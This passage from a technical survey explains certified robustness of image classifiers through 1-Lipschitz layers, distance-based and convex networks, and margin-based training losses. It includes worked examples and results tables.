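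When the columns are not at right angles, AOL may shrink the matrix more than necessary. For example, three columns of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, form a matrix with norm 1.22. AOL divides each column by √2, which reduces the norm to 0.87. Matrices that are shrunk too much reduce the range of the network's outputs, so training tends to move the weights away from them. Prach and Lampert found that the trained weights were close to orthogonal without any penalty. Araujo and colleagues add that no T that row sums of this kind can justify brings the rescaled matrix closer to orthogonal than AOL's T does.

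SLL, short for SDP-based Lipschitz layer, is Araujo and colleagues' own design. It includes the activation and a skip connection:

h(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ σ(Wᵀx + b),

where σ is a ReLU, or another activation with slopes between 0 and 1, and

T_ii = sum over j of |(WᵀW)_ij| · q_j / q_i.

The positive numbers q_i are learned. The proof of the matrix condition is the same as before, except that the two squares in AOL's inequality are weighted by q_j/q_i and q_i/q_j.

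The rest of the check uses the inequality behind LipSDP. For two inputs that differ by Δx, let Δz = WᵀΔx be the difference before the activation and Δs the difference after it, so that Δs_k(Δz_k − Δs_k) ≥ 0 for each unit k. Then

‖Δh‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4 ΔzᵀT⁻¹Δs + 4 ΔsᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹Δs

≤ ‖Δx‖² − 4 · sum over k of Δs_k(Δz_k − Δs_k) / T_kk ≤ ‖Δx‖².

The first inequality replaces WᵀW by T, and the second drops a sum that cannot be negative.

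The formula also shows why the skip connection is useful. With one input, W = −1, T = 1 and no bias, the layer computes x + 2 · max(0, −x), which is |x|. It needs only one ReLU to do this, and its bound is 1. In the example network, applying this layer to x₁ turns (x₁, x₂) into (|x₁|, x₂). An ordinary ReLU then gives (|x₁|, max(0, x₂)), so the example network has a bound of 1 in this form too.

The first published code for SLL added 10⁻⁶ to q_i in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The added term can make T too small for the proof to apply. In a correction, Araujo and colleagues replaced each q with its exponential, which is never zero.

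Setting T = ‖W‖²I in the same layer gives the older convex potential layer (CPL) of *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021). The table lists other constructions, where θ denotes the free parameters.

| Layer | Formula | Why it is 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | exp(θ − θᵀ) | the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | its columns are orthonormal |
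| Cholesky | θL⁻ᵀ, where θᵀθ = LLᵀ | its columns are orthonormal |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, with fewer columns than rows in θ | it is a reflection |
| BCOP | a kernel assembled from small orthogonal matrices | each factor preserves length |
| Sandwich | √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I and Ψ is diagonal | the slope inequality, as for SLL |

### Why ReLUs waste the constraint

A certificate is exact only if the margin falls as fast as the Lipschitz constant allows all the way to the decision boundary. For two classes, the ideal score is the distance to the boundary, whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. A 1-Lipschitz network can match this score only if the gradient keeps length 1 through every layer during backpropagation, because no layer can lengthen a gradient that has shrunk.

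A ReLU sets the gradient of every inactive unit to zero. Anil and colleagues study networks in which every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and every activation acts on single units, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all meet these conditions. They prove that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear, so it cannot compute |x|. With a bound of 1, one hidden layer of ReLUs can at best compute |x|/2, which halves every radius. Anil and colleagues also observed that networks kept most of their ReLUs active during training, which preserves the gradient but makes the network nearly linear.

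Their alternative, GroupSort, divides the hidden units into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. It is still nonlinear, because the rearrangement depends on the input. GroupSort with groups of two is the MaxMin unit.

MaxMin and the absolute value are equivalent up to a rotation. To sort the pair (1, 3), we can rotate it by 45° to get (1 − 3)/√2 and (1 + 3)/√2, take the absolute value of the first number, and rotate back to get (3, 1). The absolute value folds the plane along a line, and a deep network of this kind folds its input space repeatedly without stretching it.

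Residual layers such as SLL keep the ReLU but add its output to a copy of the input. An inactive unit then leaves the input's gradient unchanged instead of setting it to zero.

Experiments support the residual designs more clearly than they support the argument about gradients. Prach, Brau and colleagues trained seven kinds of layer under equal conditions in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) and found that those with a built-in skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better. AOL, CPL and SLL can all shrink gradients, but the experiments showed no sign that this hurt training.

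### What can these networks represent?

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on a closed, bounded set of inputs. The proof relies on a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions has this property if it meets two conditions:

- whenever it contains f and g, it also contains max(f, g) and min(f, g),
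- for any two inputs and any two target values that differ by no more than the inputs' distance, it contains a function that takes those values there.

GroupSort networks appear to meet the first condition easily. Run the networks for f and g side by side and sort their two outputs.

The two networks run side by side on the same input, so their first weight matrices are stacked into one taller matrix. Under the max norm, the size of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, so stacking two matrices does not raise it above the larger of the two. Under the Euclidean norm, stacking two copies of a matrix multiplies its norm by √2, which breaks the 1-Lipschitz constraint. The theorem therefore holds for the max norm, but most certificates use the Euclidean norm.

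*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) uses a mixed norm to measure inputs in Euclidean distance. This norm constrains only the length of each row of the first matrix, so stacking more rows doesn't violate the constraint. The constraint guarantees that each logit is 1-Lipschitz, but not the logit vector as a whole, so the margin may change at a rate of up to 2 instead of √2.

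*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) shows that, under the ordinary Euclidean constraint, MaxMin restricts which functions a network can represent, even when there is only one input. The paper proposes an activation shaped like the letter N, which rises, falls and rises again with slopes of 1 and −1.

In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025), Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb prove that, in the Euclidean norm, 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set. ReLUs are therefore a poor choice only in networks without skip connections. In a version that adds sorting, layers of width d + 3 are enough for d inputs if the network can be as deep as necessary.

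Both theorems cover functions with one output, and according to Brau and colleagues, nobody knows whether they extend to functions with several outputs. A classifier with K classes needs K logits that jointly satisfy the Lipschitz constraint. The theorems also guarantee only that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it.

### Convolutions

A convolution can have a norm above 1 even if its reshaped kernel is orthogonal, because its patches overlap. For example, the one-channel kernel (1, 1, 1)/√3 has length 1 as a row but a norm of 1.73 as a convolution.

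AOL calculates a scaling factor directly from the kernel. For one channel, it slides the kernel over itself and, at each offset, multiplies the overlapping entries and adds the products. It then divides the kernel by the square root of the sum of the absolute values of these results. The kernel (−1, 2, −1) gives 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1, whose absolute values add up to 16, so AOL divides by 4, which is exactly this convolution's norm on a long signal. With several channels, the same calculation gives one factor per input channel. The amount of computation depends on the kernel size and the number of channels, but not on the image size.

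Trockman and Kolter instead apply the Cayley transform to the small matrix at each frequency of a wrap-around convolution. The resulting matrices all preserve length, so the convolution does too. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 frequencies, and each requires inverting a c × c matrix, where c is the number of channels.

The method has some practical limits. It assumes that the image wraps around at its edges, and the resulting kernel can be as large as the image. A convolution that moves two pixels at a time discards information, so it has no inverse. Trockman and Kolter reduce the resolution by the same amount by moving each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels, which loses no information.

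Updating a kernel directly with an optimiser that preserves orthogonality would avoid these transforms, but Brau and colleagues know of no such method for kernels.

### LipNeXt: shifts in place of kernels

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the difficulty by not using kernels. Its network learns only orthogonal matrices that act on the channels at each pixel, and it moves information between pixels by shifting some of the channels.

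1. Add a learned number for each pixel position to all channels.
2. Multiply the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels up by one pixel, and equal shares down, left and right. Pixels that leave at one edge return at the opposite edge.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

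The first four steps preserve every distance because they only add constants, rotate or reflect vectors, and rearrange entries. The absolute value never increases a distance. Before the final classification, the network replaces each channel with its Euclidean length over all pixels. This step is also 1-Lipschitz, since the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the length of their difference.

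Without the shifts, R and Rᵀ would cancel and each block would treat every pixel separately. Removing the shifts lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels lowered it to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

The paper justifies the shifts with a theorem that a wrap-around convolution on one channel preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem is false as stated, because the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length on a signal of three pixels. It does hold for kernels that are small relative to the image. A length-preserving kernel must be at right angles to every shifted copy of itself. If a small kernel has two or more non-zero entries, some shift makes only its two outermost entries overlap. Their product is not zero, so the kernel is not at right angles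 to that shifted copy.

LipNeXt trains the matrices with the rotation update W · exp(−αA). Computing a matrix exponential exactly is slow, but the steps are small, so the optimiser usually needs only the first few terms of the series I + X + X²/2 + …, where X = −αA. It stops at the squared term when the Frobenius norm of X is below 0.05. The truncated series then stretches some directions slightly, by at most about two parts in ten million per step. Over 5,000 such steps, the stretch could reach 0.1%, so the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data).

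### The remaining cost is in training

There is no need to compute a 1-Lipschitz network's constant separately, but enforcing the constraint takes time and memory at every training step. Prach and colleagues give leading-order formulas for both. The table applies them to a single layer with 3 × 3 kernels and 256 channels on a 16 × 16 grid. For comparison, an ordinary convolution of this size takes about 39 billion multiplications on a batch of 256 images.

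| Layer | Multiplications to prepare the weights | Memory to prepare the weights | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 2.4 MB | one convolution |
| CPL | 0.15 billion | 2.6 MB | two convolutions |
| AOL | 1.4 billion | 12 MB | one convolution |
| SLL | 1.4 billion | 12 MB | two convolutions |
| Cayley | 4.3 billion | 101 MB | Fourier transforms and products |
| LOT | 172 billion | 2.7 GB | Fourier transforms and products |

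LOT takes a lot of computation and memory because it runs ten iterations of a matrix algorithm at every frequency and stores the intermediate results for backpropagation. Its largest network did not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on an A100 graphics processor.

SOC does its extra computation on the images instead. It approximates the exponential by applying a convolution five times in each layer during training and twelve times during prediction, and it cannot store a finished kernel. Prach and colleagues found that SOC took about three times as long to train as an ordinary network, while CPL was only slightly slower than an ordinary network. AOL and SLL were comparable to CPL in small networks but slower in wide ones, because the computation needed for their rescaling grows with the cube of the number of channels. Cayley, LOT and BCOP took much longer.

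Training time also limits how large a network is worth training. When networks of four sizes were each trained for 24 hours on one processor, the second-largest usually reached the best certified accuracy, because the largest completed too few passes through the data. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL for most purposes, SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when predictions have to be fast.

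However, the ranking depends on the implementation. Araujo and colleagues report 163 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 for a CPL network with 236 million parameters, but 105 seconds for an SLL network of the same size. Their smallest SLL network, with 41 million parameters, took 20 seconds, and a Cayley network half that size took 30.

After training, networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers are much faster than methods that must compute a constant. On four graphics processors, Araujo and colleagues' largest SLL network processed the Tiny-ImageNet validation set in 8 seconds. A network that relied on local Lipschitz bounds took 41 minutes.

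LipNeXt has since made much larger networks affordable. The figures below are for ImageNet, on a machine with eight H100 processors.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, trained with a GloRo loss | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet, built from BRO layers | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

The smaller LipNeXt has nearly 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but trains faster, partly because it uses 16-bit arithmetic. This arithmetic caused occasional overflow in LiResNet, and BRONet cannot fully use it because its Fourier transforms need complex numbers.

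## Which other restrictions make the constant known or easy to compute?

Bounding every layer in Euclidean distance leaves two problems. The certified radius can still be much smaller than the true distance to the boundary, and it gives only a weak guarantee against max-norm changes. In d dimensions, a Euclidean radius r guarantees a max-norm radius of only r/√d, which is about r/55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates. Some networks avoid the first problem by fixing the length of the margin's gradient, and others avoid the second by computing distances instead of weighted sums. The constant of a convex network is not known in advance, but in some norms it is easier to compute.

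### Scores that equal the distance to the boundary

A two-class classifier needs only one score F, whose sign gives the prediction. If F is 1-Lipschitz, then |F(x)| is a certified radius. This radius is exact if F is the signed distance function, which equals the distance to the decision boundary on one side and minus that distance on the other.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof that the signed distance function of a two-class classifier is 1-Lipschitz. If x and y are in the same class, the triangle inequality shows that their distances to the boundary differ by at most ‖x − y‖. If they are in different classes, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so the two distances add up to at most ‖x − y‖. The 1-Lipschitz constraint therefore never rules out an exact certificate, but it is difficult to build a network that computes the signed distance.

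In the example network, class 3 is never predicted, so one score can separate class 1 from class 2. The signed distance is min(|x₁|, (|x₁| − x₂)/√2), and both expressions inside the minimum have gradients of length 1.

| Input | Margin / global constant | Signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (3, −1) | 2.12 | 2.83 |
| (3, −4) | 2.12 | 3 |

A signed distance function has a gradient of length 1 wherever the gradient exists. *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) uses a partial converse. If a smooth function's gradient has length 1 in a region around the boundary, the function equals the signed distance close to the boundary. From a point x with a positive score F(x), moving against the gradient lowers the score by 1 per unit of distance, so the path reaches the boundary after a length of F(x). No path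 can be shorter, because the score cannot fall any faster.

The only smooth functions with a gradient of length 1 on the whole space are affine, so a nonlinear classifier needs kinks, and these can make the certificate inexact. Suppose a score with one input equals x up to x = 1, falls with slope −1 until x = 1.5, and then rises with slope 1. At x = 1.5 the score is 0.5, which certifies a valid radius of 0.5, but the boundary is at x = 0, three times as far away.

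### Unitary-gradient networks

In a unitary-gradient network, every pairwise margin has a gradient of length 1 except at kinks. Brau and colleagues achieve this with two conditions:

- In every layer before the last, the matrix J of partial derivatives has orthonormal rows, so JJᵀ = I. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by J, which then preserves its length.
- Any two rows of the last weight matrix are exactly 1 apart.

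Orthogonal convolutions, absolute values, MaxMin units and max pooling over separate windows can all have orthonormal rows in J. This is impossible for ReLUs and for any layer with more outputs than inputs, so the number of values in the network never increases from one layer to the next. The network has five blocks of two convolutions, followed by a pooling step, two dense layers and the output layer. Each block ends by moving every 2 × 2 group of pixels into four channels.

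The paper leaves out residual blocks because it was unclear whether they could meet the condition. At least one can, because x + 2 · max(0, −x), the residual form of |x|, has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

The condition on the last layer extends the method to more than two classes. If Q has orthonormal rows, any two rows of Q/√2 are a distance of 1 apart, so the certified radius equals the margin. The gain comes from keeping the gradient at full length through all the earlier layers. Removing the √2 from the formula doesn't help in itself, because it only moves that factor into the weights.

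Brau and colleagues also test a version in which an optimiser searches for rows whose pairwise distances are all 1, because they expect orthonormal rows to make training harder when there are many classes. If there are at least as many features as classes, any such set of rows equals Q/√2 for some orthonormal Q, plus one vector common to all rows. The common vector cancels in every margin, so both versions can represent the same classifiers. Their average accuracies differed by at most half a percentage point.

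Equal row distances also restrict how classes can meet. The gradients of the margins of class 1 over 2, class 2 over 3 and class 3 over 1 add up to zero, and three vectors of length 1 can do this only at 120° to one another. Away from kinks, three classes can therefore meet only at equal angles.

To test how tight the certificates were, Brau and colleagues searched for the misclassified point nearest to each CIFAR-10 image. The table shows the results for images with normalised pixel values. The last column gives the average ratio of the certified radius to the distance found by the search.

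| Network | Accuracy | Radius / distance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9, Cayley layers | 78.7% | 0.26 |
| LargeConvNet, BCOP layers | 79.0% | 0.44 |
| LipConvNet5, SOC layers | 78.0% | 0.52 |
| Unitary-gradient network, MaxMin | 72.6% | 0.96 |

The certificate is nearly exact, but accuracy is about six points lower. The search can overestimate the true distance, so the real ratios may be higher. Without normalisation, and with the search restricted to valid pixel values, the unitary-gradient network's ratio was 0.71, while the other networks' ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.58.

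Enlarging the unnormalised images to 256 × 256 pixels raised the unitary-gradient network's accuracy from about 70% to 78.5%, and the network then had a higher certified accuracy than the other three at every radius tested, up to 0.5. This comparison is unfair to the other networks because turning each pixel into an 8 × 8 block multiplies Euclidean distances between images by 8, so a radius of 0.5 on the enlarged image corresponds to only about 0.06 on the original. The other networks first shrank the enlarged image by keeping one pixel from each block, so they did not benefit from the larger distances. Averaging each block instead would have given them nearly the same image and made their certified radii 8 times larger.

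A suitable loss can also push an ordinary 1-Lipschitz network towards the signed distance. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) does this for one-class classification, the task of recognising whether an input belongs to a given kind of data. The network learns to separate the data from artificial samples that fill the surrounding space, with a gap between the two. The loss rewards high scores on the data and low scores elsewhere, and penalises scores with the wrong sign. The absolute value of a 1-Lipschitz score cannot exceed the input's distance to the decision boundary, so pushing the scores apart moves them closer to the signed distance.

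### Distances to prototypes

A nearest-prototype classifier stores one or more points for each class, called prototypes, and predicts the class of the prototype nearest to the input. Let a be the distance to that prototype and b the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation δ raises a by at most ‖δ‖ and lowers b by at most ‖δ‖. The prediction therefore holds as long as a + ‖δ‖ < b − ‖δ‖, which gives

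radius = (b − a) / 2.

This works for any norm without computing a constant. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on Lipschitz networks, obtain the same radius for the max norm by using the negative distance to each class's nearest stored point as that class's logit. Each logit is then 1-Lipschitz, so the usual max-norm certificate is half the margin.

Three prototypes can separate classes 1 and 2 as the example network does: (3, 0) and (−3, 0) for class 1, and (0, 3) for class 2. At (3, 1), a is 1 and b is √13 ≈ 3.61, so the certified radius is 1.30, while the true distance to the decision boundary is 1.41.

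In Euclidean distance, a sharper formula is available because the points equally far from two prototypes p and q form a plane. The distance from x to that plane is

(‖x − q‖² − ‖x − p‖²) / (2‖p − q‖),

which here equals 12/(2√18) ≈ 1.41, the exact value. With several rivals, one takes p as the nearest prototype and uses the smallest result over all prototypes q of other classes. The result is never below (b − a)/2, because ‖p − q‖ is at most ‖x − p‖ + ‖x − q‖.

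However, distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a photograph shows. A network could first turn the image into more useful features, but the radius would then be (b − a)/(2L), where L is the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Networks made of distance units

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, stack distance computations into a deep network. Each unit computes

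‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest coordinate difference between its input and its weights, plus a bias. The logits are the negatives of the last layer's outputs. With a single layer and no biases, this is a nearest-prototype classifier with one prototype per class.

The network is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm for any choice of weights. Each unit outputs a max-norm distance, so by the triangle inequality, changing its input by δ changes its output by at most ‖δ‖∞. The max norm of the change in a layer's output is the largest change in any one unit, so each layer is 1-Lipschitz, and so is a stack of them. The certified radius is therefore half the margin. No activation function is necessary, because a distance is already nonlinear.

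This proof fails for Euclidean distance. If n units have identical weights, their outputs all change by the same amount, so the layer's output can change √n times as much as its input.

Distance networks are hard to train because each unit's output depends only on the coordinate with the largest difference. In a layer that receives 5,120 values, the exact gradient is usually nonzero for just one of each unit's 5,120 weights. Zhang and colleagues instead use smoothed gradients and adapt the initialisation, normalisation and weight decay. They also prove that distance networks can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm.

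### Why weighted sums do poorly in the max norm

An ordinary network can also be made 1-Lipschitz in the max norm, usually by using 1-Lipschitz activations and keeping the sum of each unit's absolute weights at or below 1. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that such networks cannot robustly represent even simple logical functions.

If inputs are made of d zeros and ones, any two different inputs are 1 apart in the max norm, so a nearest-prototype classifier that stores all of them certifies a radius of 1/2, whatever their labels. If the label is the logical OR, the all-zero input belongs to one class and every other input to the other. There are d ways to switch a single coordinate of the all-zero input to 1.

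1. In the first layer, switching coordinate i changes a unit's output by at most |w_i|. Over all d switches, the changes in that unit add up to at most 1.
2. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such units, and its absolute weights again add up to at most 1. The changes in this unit over all d switches therefore also add up to at most 1. Repeating the argument shows that the same is true of each logit.
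3. For the two logits together, the changes add up to at most 2, so at least one switch changes them by a total of at most 2/d.
4. This switch must change the prediction, so the margins before and after it add up to at most 2/d. One of them is at most 1/d, which certifies a radius of at most 1/(2d).

For 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, the limit is about 0.0006 instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for every non-constant function that depends only on the number of ones in the input, including AND, majority and parity.

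Changing the activation does not help, because the proof requires only that the activation be 1-Lipschitz. The same limit applies even to the absolute value, which preserves the length of gradients. The example network avoids the problem because each logit depends on a single coordinate.

Taking the maximum of the coordinates also avoids it. The maximum is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm, but each of the d switches raises the maximum from 0 to 1, so its changes add up to d. A distance unit whose weights and bias all equal −c returns this maximum, provided that no coordinate is below −c.

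MaxMin units compare only two values at a time, so a network of them must be deep to find the maximum of many coordinates. With M layers and d coordinates between 0 and 1, where M is at most log₂ d, the error is at least 1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d for some input. For four layers and 784 coordinates, this is 0.495, hardly better than always answering 1/2. Two layers of distance units can compute any logical function exactly, but the construction writes the function as an OR of ANDs, which can require exponentially many units.

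### SortNet

Zhang and colleagues' own design, SortNet, combines weighted sums with sorting. Each unit computes

w · sort(σ(x + b)),

where b is a vector of biases, σ is a 1-Lipschitz activation such as the absolute value, and sort puts the values in descending order. The absolute weights add up to at most 1, which makes the unit 1-Lipschitz in the max norm. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives a distance unit without its added bias.

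Sorting thousands of values for every unit would make training slow. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues give the k-th largest value the fixed weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. During training, the unit drops each value with probability ρ and returns the largest one left. It returns the k-th largest if it keeps that value and drops the k − 1 larger ones, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). The average output therefore equals the weighted sum if no value is negative. For the values 4, 2 and 1 with ρ = 1/2, the average and the weighted sum are both 2.625.

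The table gives certified robust accuracies from the 2022 paper for the best variant of each method, with radii measured in the max norm. Some variants of the distance network and SortNet have a small ordinary network on top, which needs a separate interval calculation. The relaxation methods bound the range of every unit in an ordinary network.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
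|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin network | 2.0% | – | – | – |
| Relaxation methods | 93.1% | 54.0% | 35.0% | 17.6% |
| Distance network, 2021 | 93.1% | 51.1% | 35.4% | 16.3% |
| Distance network, 2022 training | 93.2% | 54.1% | 40.1% | 11.0% |
| SortNet | 93.4% | 56.9% | 40.4% | 18.2% |

The theory suggests a result like the MaxMin network's 2.0%, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. But recognising digits is not the kind of logical function the theorem covers, so the theorem does not prove that ordinary networks must fail at it.

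SortNet's advantage over relaxation methods was largest on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. At 2/255, a method called COLT certified 60.5%, more than SortNet, but took about 100,000 seconds to certify the test set, compared with 8 seconds for SortNet. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, SortNet certified 9.5% at 1/255.

### Convex networks

A ReLU network is input-convex if all its weights after the first layer are non-negative. Its output is then a convex function of the input, because sums with non-negative weights and the function max(0, z) both preserve convexity. Froese and colleagues show how to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of such an output with linear programs when distance is measured by the sum of absolute values or the max norm.

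With one hidden layer, the gradient is the sum of v_k s_k w_k over the hidden units, where s_k is the slope of unit k. If the network is convex, maximizing the gradient's norm over all combinations of slopes between 0 and 1, as SeqLip does, gives the exact constant. Because v_k is never negative, the gradient's component in a direction u is largest when s_k is 1 for units with w_k · u positive and 0 for units with w_k · u negative. An input far enough from the origin in direction u has these slopes, so the network reaches this maximum.

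The allowed gradients form a polytope, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of any point in it. The polytope may have exponentially many corners, but it has a short description as the projection of a box with one coordinate s_k per hidden unit. Hertrich and Loho proved in 2024 that the polytope for deeper input-convex networks has a similarly short description. In both cases, a linear program can therefore maximise any linear function of the gradient in polynomial time.

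- **Sum of absolute values.** The dual norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. Maximising each of the d entries and its negative takes 2d linear programs.
- **Max norm.** The dual norm is the sum of the absolute entries. Maximising the signed sum for every choice of signs takes 2^d linear programs.

With 10 inputs, the two methods require 20 and 1,024 programs. With 784 inputs, they require 1,568 and about 10²³⁶, so the max-norm method is practical only for networks with few inputs. In Euclidean distance, the problem remains W[1]-hard even for convex networks.

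The result does not extend to classifiers with several convex logits, because the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. In the example network, |x₁| and max(0, x₂) are convex, but the margin |x₁| − max(0, x₂) is not. Any ReLU network with one hidden layer is the difference of two convex networks, one containing the units with positive output weights and the other those with negative output weights. An efficient algorithm for the Lipschitz constant of margins between convex logits would therefore compute the constant of every such network, a problem that Froese and colleagues prove is NP-hard for every p-norm.

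Linear programs can still give an upper bound for such a margin if each logit's gradient is allowed to vary independently over its own polytope. When distance is measured by the sum of absolute values, this takes 2d programs per pair of classes. The bound equals the exact constant, 1, for the example network's margin over class 2, but it is 2 for max(0, x) − max(0, −x), whose constant is 1.

A two-class classifier can avoid the difference by using a single convex score and a threshold. The inputs with scores below the threshold then form a convex region. This rules out any problem where each class consists of separate clusters with the other class between them.

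## What accuracy do restricted networks give up, and how is it won back?

On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks classify more than 95% of test images correctly. LipNeXt, which has the best published results among 1-Lipschitz networks, classifies 92.7% correctly and certifies 81.7% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). On ImageNet, its best results are 57.0% classified correctly and 41.2% certified. In 2023, the leading network certified 70.1% on CIFAR-10 and 35.0% on ImageNet. Researchers have made these gains with bigger networks, artificial training images and losses that reward large margins.

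### Why a known constant is not enough

The certified radius is the margin divided by √2L, so a network needs margins that are large relative to its constant. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, does not aim for this. It turns each logit f_i into a probability, exp(f_i) divided by the sum of exp(f_j) over all classes, and returns minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. With two classes and a margin m for the true class, the loss is

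log(1 + exp(−m)).

An image with certified radius r has a margin of m = √2Lr. If L is 128, the loss is already down to 0.004 at a radius of 0.03, so enlarging the radius further barely reduces the loss. If L is 1, the loss is still 0.60 at a radius of 0.14, compared with 0.69 on the decision boundary. Every image then influences training almost equally, so the difficult images near the boundary get little extra weight.

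Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins may give certificates that are correct but close to zero. How bad this is depends on the scale of the logits. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and different fixed constants.

| L | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
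|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

The network with L = 128 is the most accurate, but its certificates are almost useless. It still classifies 32.8% of the images correctly under an attack more than three times as large as the certified distance, which suggests that it is much less steep around many images than its Lipschitz constant allows.

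### Building the radius into the loss

Tsuzuku and colleagues put the certificate into the loss. To certify a radius c for the true class y, the logits must satisfy

f_y ≥ f_i + √2cL for every rival class i.

Lipschitz-margin training adds √2cL to the logit of every incorrect class before computing the cross-entropy, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. An image then counts as correctly classified only if its certified radius is at least c. If L can vary during training, minimizing the loss also favors a smaller L.

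In the example network, the input (2, 1.5) belongs to class 1 and has logits 2, 1.5 and 0. With L = 1, its certified radius is 0.35. One training step with c = 1 works as follows.

1. Add 1.41 to the rivals, which gives 2, 2.91 and 1.41.
2. Compute the probabilities: 0.247, 0.616 and 0.137.
3. Compute the slope of the loss for each logit, which is its probability, minus 1 for the true class: −0.753, 0.616 and 0.137.
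4. Subtract these slopes from the logits' biases, using a step size of 1. Biases do not affect L.

The logits at this input become 2.75, 0.88 and −0.14, and the certified radius rises to 1.32. The same step with ordinary cross-entropy would raise it to 0.90. But at (1, 4), which belongs to class 2, the radius falls from 2.12 to 1.15. The loss determines how the network divides the space between images of different classes, and a larger radius for one image can mean a smaller radius for another.

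This loss raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02 on a small network in 2018. Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, while accuracy under an attack of size 0.5 rose from 21.0% to 55.1%, but the median certified radius was only about 0.03. Setting c very large does not help, because the best solution is then a constant function. Its L is 0, so the method adds nothing to the rivals.

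### Offset and temperature

Later losses add a second adjustment. With two classes, they have the form

t · log(1 + exp((a − m)/t)),

where a is the offset, or target margin, and t is the temperature. Setting a = √2cL and t = 1 gives Lipschitz-margin training. As t approaches 0, the loss approaches the hinge loss max(0, a − m), which ignores every image that has reached its target.

When the temperature t is high, the loss keeps falling noticeably as margins grow past the target. For an image whose margin exceeds the target by 1, the slope of the loss is 0.02 when t is 0.25 and 0.44 when t is 4. Brau and colleagues note that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy more.

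### Many rivals at once

The logit of GloRo's "not certified" class is the largest value of f_i + εK_ij over the rivals i of the predicted class j. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including "not certified". At (2, 1.5) with ε = 1, the extra logit is 1.5 + √2 ≈ 2.91, which is larger than the predicted class's logit of 2, so the network abstains.

The extra logit depends only on the strongest competing class, so training that widens the margin over that class can let another become the strongest. Hu and colleagues found that in the first 100 epochs, the strongest competing class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of Tiny-ImageNet images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

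Their EMMA loss (short for Efficient Margin Maximization) handles all rivals together. It computes the radius already certified against each rival, limits it to the range from 0 to ε, multiplies it by the pairwise constant and adds the result to that rival's logit. At (2, 1.5) with ε = 1:

- Class 2 has a certified distance of 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35. Adding 0.35 · √2 = 0.5 raises its logit from 1.5 to 2, level with class 1.
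- Class 3 has a certified distance of 2, which EMMA limits to 1. Its logit rises from 0 to 1.

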